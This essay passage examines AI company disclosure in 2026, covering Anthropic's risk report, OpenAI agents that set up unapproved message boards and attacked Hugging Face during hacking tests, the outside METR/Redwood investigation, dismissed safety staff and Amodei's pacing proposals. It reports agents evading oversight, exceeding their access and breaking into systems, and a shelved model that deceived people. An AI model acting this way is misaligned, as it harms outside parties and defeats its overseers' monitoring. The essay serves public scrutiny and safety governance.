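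Outside reviewers, unlike readers, can compare the public and unredacted versions of a report. METR (2025), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, saw both versions of a pilot report by Anthropic and concluded that the redactions were justified on balance. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) covered one section of the February report. For that review, METR read five passages that the public could not see and received answers to more than two dozen questions. It also expected Anthropic to revise the public text to reflect changes that METR had taken into account in its review. This is much better than asking readers to trust the company. But unless its trust asks for one, Anthropic has to obtain a full external review only if both its models cross its threshold for automating AI research and the public report omits information that a reader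 would need to assess the conclusions. The company's own officers and overseers again judge whether both conditions hold.

### The risk report of August 2026

On August 14, 2026, Anthropic published its second Risk Report, which is 186 pages long and covers events up to July 15. Its most serious disclosure concerned the platforms where outside workers rate the company's models. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the filters meant to stop models from helping to make biological weapons did not run there. Over eleven months, roughly 50,000 people had about 133 million exchanges on these platforms, and the setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs.

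Anthropic then used a model to search every message people had sent. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and most of the others were deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company considers it very unlikely that the gap raised real-world risk, but says the discovery makes it more likely that similar problems exist. It also revised its February report's verdict from "very low" to "low".

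That correction shows that a company can disclose only what it has looked for. Anthropic's first verdict was sincere and public, but it was wrong because in February the company had not thought of the contractor platforms as a source of risk. No rule on redactions would have revealed that gap. METR could not have been expected to find it either, since it had reviewed a different section.

Anthropic deliberately withheld other material. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an independent blogger's reading, notes that the public version mentions simple ways to disable the company's monitoring of its AI agents but gives the details only in the unredacted version. The stated reason is to keep the details out of search indexes and training data, where future models might pick them up. The blogger considers the decision reasonable but thinks it still leaves a gap in transparency.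 It is a good example of a secret kept under an announced rule, because readers know that the weakness exists, roughly what it concerns and why they cannot read more.

The redaction of an entire incident is more troubling. Anthropic had an instance of its Claude Mythos 5 model review a draft of the report, with access to internal messages and code, and published the result. The review called the report candid overall but criticized the company for fully redacting an incident that was among the most informative about whether its models behave as intended, and suggested that Anthropic could have published an abstracted account. Anthropic called the criticisms fair. The review took 24 minutes and was not independent, since the reviewer was the company's own product, and the model may have misjudged what was important. Still, the public learned from it that the incident existed and that a less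 drastic redaction might have been possible, which is more than a bare justification would have revealed.

The secret is shallower inside Anthropic, where at least 200 employees receive the full report and can complain if they think the public version misleads. Until July, the company had promised the full report to all staff with regular clearance. It narrowed the group because some information had become too sensitive as the company grew. Its trust has been able to request an outside review since April but has not requested one of this report, The Next Web reports. An outside review would have been the easiest way to find out whether the incident had to stay secret.

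Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic for voluntarily disclosing alarming facts and says the report made him moderately more positive, provided that the company is not leaving out the worst. He also approves of its covering both the absolute risk from Anthropic's models and the extra risk they add to what other developers already cause. Covering both matters for the relaxation rule because if a company publishes only the extra risk, its contribution will seem small whenever its rivals are reckless, and people will not learn how dangerous the overall situation is.

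Zvi is less happy with the thresholds. For new biological weapons, Anthropic used to ask whether a model could "significantly help" a threat actor and now asks whether it could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The company says its models may provide significant help but do not meet the new threshold. Zvi finds the narrower definition reasonable as a main scenario but worries that it ignores other routes to a weapon. He now expects that when a leading developer's model technically crosses a threshold in a way that seems harmless, the developer will change the threshold. Anthropic disclosed the change and its reason, so people can argue about it, but a threshold that the company moves as its models approach it gives the public little idea of what the company will do next.

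### What the indices measure

Readers who cannot work through 186 pages may turn to organizations that grade the companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* has experts grade safety practices. In the July 2026 edition, Anthropic came first and no developer scored above a C+. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, measures how much a company discloses. It gives each company a point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, covering matters such as training data, computing power and how people use the models.

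In the December 2025 edition, the average score was 40 out of 100, down from 58 the year before. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. The researchers had also revised the indicators and added companies, so the drop does not prove that companies became that much more secretive. Openness may be easier for a company like IBM, which is not competing to build the most powerful models.

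Neither index shows whether a company applies its competitor clause honestly. Companies earn points for disclosure whether or not they are right about their rivals, and the safety grades are based on public material and the companies' own survey answers. Disclosure can also make a careful company look worse. Graders can mark Anthropic down for the 133 million unfiltered exchanges because Anthropic found and published them. The Next Web notes that no rival has published anything comparable about its own safeguards, which may mean that the rivals had no such gap, that they have not looked, or that they looked and did not publish what they found.

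## July to December 2026: calls to slow down, outside evaluators and dismissed researchers

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a public statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. They thought the world might need to buy time, but that each company and country "is under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" down. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed for a deliberate slowdown, but did not call for a pause.

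### What the employees admitted

The signatories included people who direct the research themselves, among them Dario Amodei of Anthropic, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon and Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. Sam Altman had made a similar argument about an unstoppable technology in 2015, in an email that few people saw for years. This time, senior people at competing companies described the pressure publicly while they were still under it, and announcing it did not defeat anyone's plans.

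In the invented case of labs A and B, neither lab could tell that the other would also prefer that both hold back. The statement provided some of that knowledge. John Schulman, the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he signed because it "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". This is close to Luban's second grade of publicity, in which people know that others know too. But the signatories gave no estimates of the danger with and without a race, and those who added comments did so in a personal capacity. The statement committed no company to anything, so an executive could sign it and then approve a faster schedule without contradicting the text.

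*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes an unofficial copy of the list, saved on July 28, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Nearly a quarter had withheld their names, even though the request was mild and some of their own bosses had endorsed it. They may have feared their employers, or only wanted to avoid attention. Bruno's argument for letting small campaign donors stay anonymous seems to apply to them, but the public can't ask an anonymous engineer what she has seen.

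### Who learned about the Hugging Face attack, and from whom

In the same month, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was running on hacking tests began communicating through a channel the company had not approved and attacked Hugging Face. People at OpenAI then had to decide what to tell others and when.

PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted on July 21 that its unreleased models had caused an incident Hugging Face had made public the week before. OpenAI had found out almost by accident. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), after an internal investigation OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel its credentials and learned that they had already been canceled because the agents had used them in the attack. Combs's *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*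 (2026) reports that two days after the admission, the FBI declined to comment while others called for more transparency.

On August 5, OpenAI gave a much longer history at Black Hat, a security conference. Its agents had been leaving one another messages on an internal server since May. On July 4 they overloaded the server and caused an outage. OpenAI then deleted the messages and fixed the flaw the agents had exploited. On July 7 it approved restarting its experiments. The next day agents set up a new message board, and by July 11 they were attacking Hugging Face.

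A publicity test should examine the human decision to restart testing. OpenAI could easily announce the rule "we resume testing once we have fixed the flaw we found". If the real rule was "we resume testing before we understand what happened, because a rival is close", the restart was a race decision and much harder to defend. OpenAI's disclosures about the restart don't show which rule it followed.

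### Three investigators and seven questions

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published on August 26, is the fullest outside account. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. OpenAI first gave them two days of access at the end of July and about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they noted gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and added nearly 1,200 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. Their objections evidently led OpenAI to provide more data. A company that only publishes a report and waits for comments gets less from outside criticism.

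The two sides had agreed on seven questions, which left out how the behavior arose in training, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how well the company investigated itself, and a later episode in which agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. The investigators could not run the experimental model behind about 95% of the agents in the attack. They also had to rely on another OpenAI model to read most of the transcripts, and some copies of that model had taken part in the attack.

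OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a general description of its scope and terms. Citing intellectual property, it let the investigators quote the agents' raw reasoning only thirty times, although their private version had more than a hundred such passages. The investigators marked where they had paraphrased, and wrote at the top that, except where noted, OpenAI had redacted nothing else important to their conclusions. This is a fairly good example of second-order publicity, and it also lets readers learn how much the missing material matters from someone who has seen it.

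In a more worrying footnote, Wijk and colleagues write that METR depends on good working relationships with companies, and that they were conscious their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again. They stand by their findings but admit that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, and readers cannot tell which ones.

LessWrong readers argued about this under the heading *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*. One thought that no other industry would call such a report independent, because further access depends on OpenAI's goodwill. Another admitted the limits but considered the report much better than having only the company's version. Both points seem right. The company's version, which came out the same week according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), left a lot out. In *METR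 and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) found that the company's version mostly confirmed what he already knew and showed little reflection on its decisions or safety culture. He was far more impressed with the outsiders' account, but their seven questions didn't cover those topics either.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says a thorough inquiry would need the ability to run every model involved, complete transcripts, interviews with staff, and searches of the training data for similar behavior. METR also thinks that narrower first investigations could give the public basic facts sooner. The August report works well as a first investigation of that kind, but it can't settle whether OpenAI behaved well, because it was not allowed to cover that question.

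### Amodei's September plan

Amodei cited the attack in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay arguing that companies must improve their models more slowly. His plan has three steps. First, each leading company admits *embedded evaluators*, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government help where competition law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

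The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine both its finished models and how it trains them. Amodei committed Anthropic to this step without waiting for anyone else and called on governments to require it of other companies. He also wrote that "society must have a say in how this technology is used" and that a slower pace would give the public time to deliberate.

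This appears to endorse actual publicity, but the plan assigns work to companies, evaluators and governments. The public gets more time but can influence a company only through the laws its representatives pass. An evaluator's report helps the public mainly if it is published and covers the decisions people would want to dispute.

Karpf criticized the first step. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks, and Karpf answered that bank supervisors are there only because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Without that government power, he expected evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse. He also asked who would pay them. If they earned a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earned, they would eventually apply for the engineers' jobs.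 If Anthropic's own backers paid them competitive salaries, they would hardly be independent.

The investigation at OpenAI partly supports him, though money was not the main problem there. METR took no payment, only free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000, which it used for the analysis. The wish to keep companies willing to invite outsiders in influenced the drafting. A legal right of entry would solve that problem, and better salaries would not, because evaluators could then offend a company and still come back.

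The White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29 created no such right. Amodei counts it as support for similar steps across the industry, but audits under it are voluntary, and a company that refuses one faces no penalty. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* would rate an arrangement without consequences as failing. That may be too harsh for the accord as a whole, because a public expectation that companies will admit auditors makes a refusal more conspicuous, and a company that refuses can lose recruits and customers. But the companies with the most to hide will also accept those losses most readily.

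### A shelved model

A day before the accord, the public learned that OpenAI had dropped the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to Reuters in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that it deceived people more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorized to do.

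OpenAI accepted a delay and gave a reason that critics could hold against its next model, which is evidence that not every company in the race releases whatever it has. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November. To judge whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, an outsider would need to know the standard the first model failed as well as the second model's results, because a company can lower the standard until its model passes.

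Another concern about the Astra models had reached the public through a leak. On September 1 *The Information* published an article about a technique behind Astra that had raised security concerns. Developers check their models partly by reading the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Pachocki has publicly called the usefulness of such monitoring "fragile and unfortunately trending in a negative direction", so OpenAI was not hiding the general problem, and its staff were discussing with other companies how to avoid a race toward models that nobody can monitor. But outsiders could not weigh a particular design against that danger until somebody leaked it.

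### Two accounts of three dismissals

On October 1 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) identifies them as Tomek Korbak, who had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on that investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a program manager.

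OpenAI said the three researchers "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It told *Fortune* that it had found a pattern of misconduct and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the attack. On October 9, after the researchers had responded publicly, it repeated that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). OpenAI did not publish the specific reasons for the dismissals.

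The researchers gave their account in a letter to the bodies that oversee safety at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking the Astra story, which they say undermined their own work on limits between companies. They write that the investigation had no precedent, that internal policies "were being developed in real time", and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood. They say Balesni discussed monitoring with other companies with the knowledge of board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details before sharing documents. They also say that Wang had access to an executive's email for recruiting, that she had asked the IT department to end it, and that when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

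Korbak added that OpenAI had told him, in conversation, not in writing, that it dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job", he said.

Outsiders cannot settle who is right. The letter comes from people with reputations to defend, and the company may have evidence about individuals that it cannot fairly publish. But the two sides also disagree about the policies themselves, which OpenAI says were clear and the researchers say were still being written. OpenAI could publish its rules on what staff could tell METR in July and August without affecting anyone's privacy, giving the date of each and removing anything that would help an attacker.

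The result of the hypothetical test depends heavily on the content of those rules. Any company can announce that it dismisses people who mishandle confidential information, but one that had promised evaluators employee-like access, as Altman had on September 12, could not also announce that it dismisses employees who are too frank with them. The evaluators would then know that the staff they interviewed were guarding their words, and the access would lose most of its value. In their letter, the researchers ask OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety organizations, and its answer would show which of the two rules it follows.

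Evaluators depend more on employees' willingness to speak openly than on office access. Wijk and colleagues had to ask OpenAI's researchers how the company had compiled the data, and they requested more data partly because of what they learned. Wang said the dismissals were a message to everyone still at OpenAI that they could be next if they raised concerns or worked closely with outside groups. Her claim that colleagues are afraid is hard to verify, because frightened people seldom say so on the record. According to the letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed the July statement, about a third of all signatories, so fear at OpenAI would silence a large part of the group that had spoken up. California's law protects employees who take evidence of serious danger to officials, but it does not protect what they say to METR.

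### Questions a company cannot decline

In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. On November 16 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

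The main advantage of compelled disclosure is that the company does not choose the questions. METR's agreement did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, but that is the central issue in California's lawsuit. If the case reaches trial, lawyers could ask why OpenAI restarted its experiments on July 7 and whether anyone mentioned a competitor.

An agency may keep subpoenaed material confidential while it investigates, so officials can see it long before anyone else does. A trial is public but slow, as Musk's lawsuit showed. A company that lets investigators record everything its agents did also gives its opponents in court a useful document, and its lawyers may advise against doing so again. The remedy is probably to make incident investigations compulsory, so that secretive companies face the same legal risk as careful ones.

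### The November proposals

In the second part of his essay, at the end of November, Amodei again argued for staying in the race, calling stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" for much the same reasons he had given in September. He then proposed five principles for American legislation: mandatory risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improving AI, and pacing of the most advanced models in general.

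The first two extend what the companies already partly do. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* had proposed that developers publish regular reports on their overall risk and regularly engage independent evaluators, which goes beyond the laws in California and New York. The fourth is newer and addresses Amodei's concern about *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI models build their successors, at the extreme without any human intervention or understanding. He suggests a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before anyone may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. A qualified agency could lengthen this period.

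Amodei also rejects two protections that companies often ask for. He wants a federal law to mainly set a minimum that states can exceed, and he does not want developers who comply with it to be shielded from lawsuits over harm. His position partly answers Karpf's complaint that the industry wants to regulate itself, since evaluators under such a law would have government backing.

Anthropic's conduct falls short of the proposal. After training a model that advances the state of the art, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure on AI companies from investors and competitors. Anthropic also delayed the first main stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no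 safety incident caused the delay and that the delay had helped the company find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems. In October, Anthropic agreed to let METR assess its models and safety practices. METR reported in November that AI help was making Anthropic's models improve nearly twice as fast.

Amodei published both numbers, so anyone can compare how long Anthropic will wait alone with how long it thinks all companies should wait together. The gap is 46 to 76 days per model. This unusually exact admission makes the maxim easy to state: "We wait two weeks by ourselves, and longer when our rivals must wait too." Announcing the maxim does not defeat it. If the announcement persuades legislators, it may even help the company get the longer wait it says it wants.

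Whether people at risk should accept the rule is a separate question. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI beyond human control. A delay of fourteen days for each would then total 84 days. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay or avoid it, whatever others do. His conclusion depends on estimates of how likely catastrophe is and what rivals would do if Anthropic stopped, and labs A and B needed to publish the same kind of estimates.

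Mowshowitz accepts more of the plan but objects to the strategy behind it. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees with Amodei about lawsuits and state laws. But it reads him as admitting that Anthropic races toward superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, in order to set a good example on safety, and that this draws competitors into both the race and the competition on safety. Since Mowshowitz considers even Anthropic's safety practices badly inadequate, he thinks the example doesn't justify the race. He adds that by Amodei's own account a company can set an example from second place. This is a strong objection to the race rule because it uses only premises that Amodei has published. Amodei replies that the example is less powerful from second place, so the dispute depends on how much less, which nobody has measured.

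David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objected from the other side, calling the November plan "regulatory capture" (a company shaping the rules to suit itself), according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (2026). Karpf had made a similar charge in September, though he wants tougher enforcement. The charge fits some of the principles better than others. Anthropic already tests its models and publishes risk reports, so a law requiring both would burden its rivals more. A wait of 60 to 90 days would most affect whichever company had the most capable model, and it would bind Anthropic to at least four times the delay it now accepts. A company's expected gain from a rule it proposes matters little if the rule would protect the public and legislators know about the gain when they vote.

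### The companies that said less

Much of this record comes from Anthropic and OpenAI, which published more for people to criticize. Companies that published less should not be judged more favorably for it. Wijk and colleagues note that improvised message boards have also appeared in incidents with other companies' agents, and Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic.

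At Google and Meta, individual employees often said more than the companies. In her comment on the July statement, Laura Weidinger, a research scientist at Google, warned against a "mindless race" without assurances on governance and safety. Zhao, at Meta, commented that the leading laboratories were very close to AI that could exceed the best people on almost every measure of intelligence, and that this would bring unprecedented risks. Readers can learn from these comments that senior people at both companies understand the danger, but not what rule either company follows when a rival is about to launch. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has publicly supported being able to slow down, as another signatory from Google pointed out, and Elon Musk welcomed Amodei's September plan. Chief executives can make such statements without disclosing a schedule, a threshold or a test result.

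The argument for racing is partly about Chinese developers. None of them has published a full safety framework, so Americans have little evidence for or against the claim that they are less careful. People in China have no more reason to trust American companies that describe themselves as the careful ones. Amodei notes that the White House has taken steps toward a hotline with China for reporting incidents. The hotline would let each government learn about the other's accidents, but citizens of either country would hear about them only if their own government chose to disclose them.

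### What the public was asked

Opinion polls come closest to asking the public directly. In the spring of 2025, Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank on technology and national security, asked more than 3,000 American adults to choose between two priorities for government. Eighty percent wanted it to maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly, and nine percent wanted AI developed as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules.

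The result suggests that the public does not share the companies' hurry. It is weaker evidence against the race rule, because defenders of that rule also say they want safety, and they argue that slowing down alone would give the lead to someone worse. Many of the 80 percent might change their answer if they believed that. Others might ask, as Karpf does, why they should believe it. To test the rule, a survey question would have to describe the rival, give the danger in numbers and offer a slowdown that binds every company. Respondents could answer it properly only if the companies had first published their estimates of the danger.
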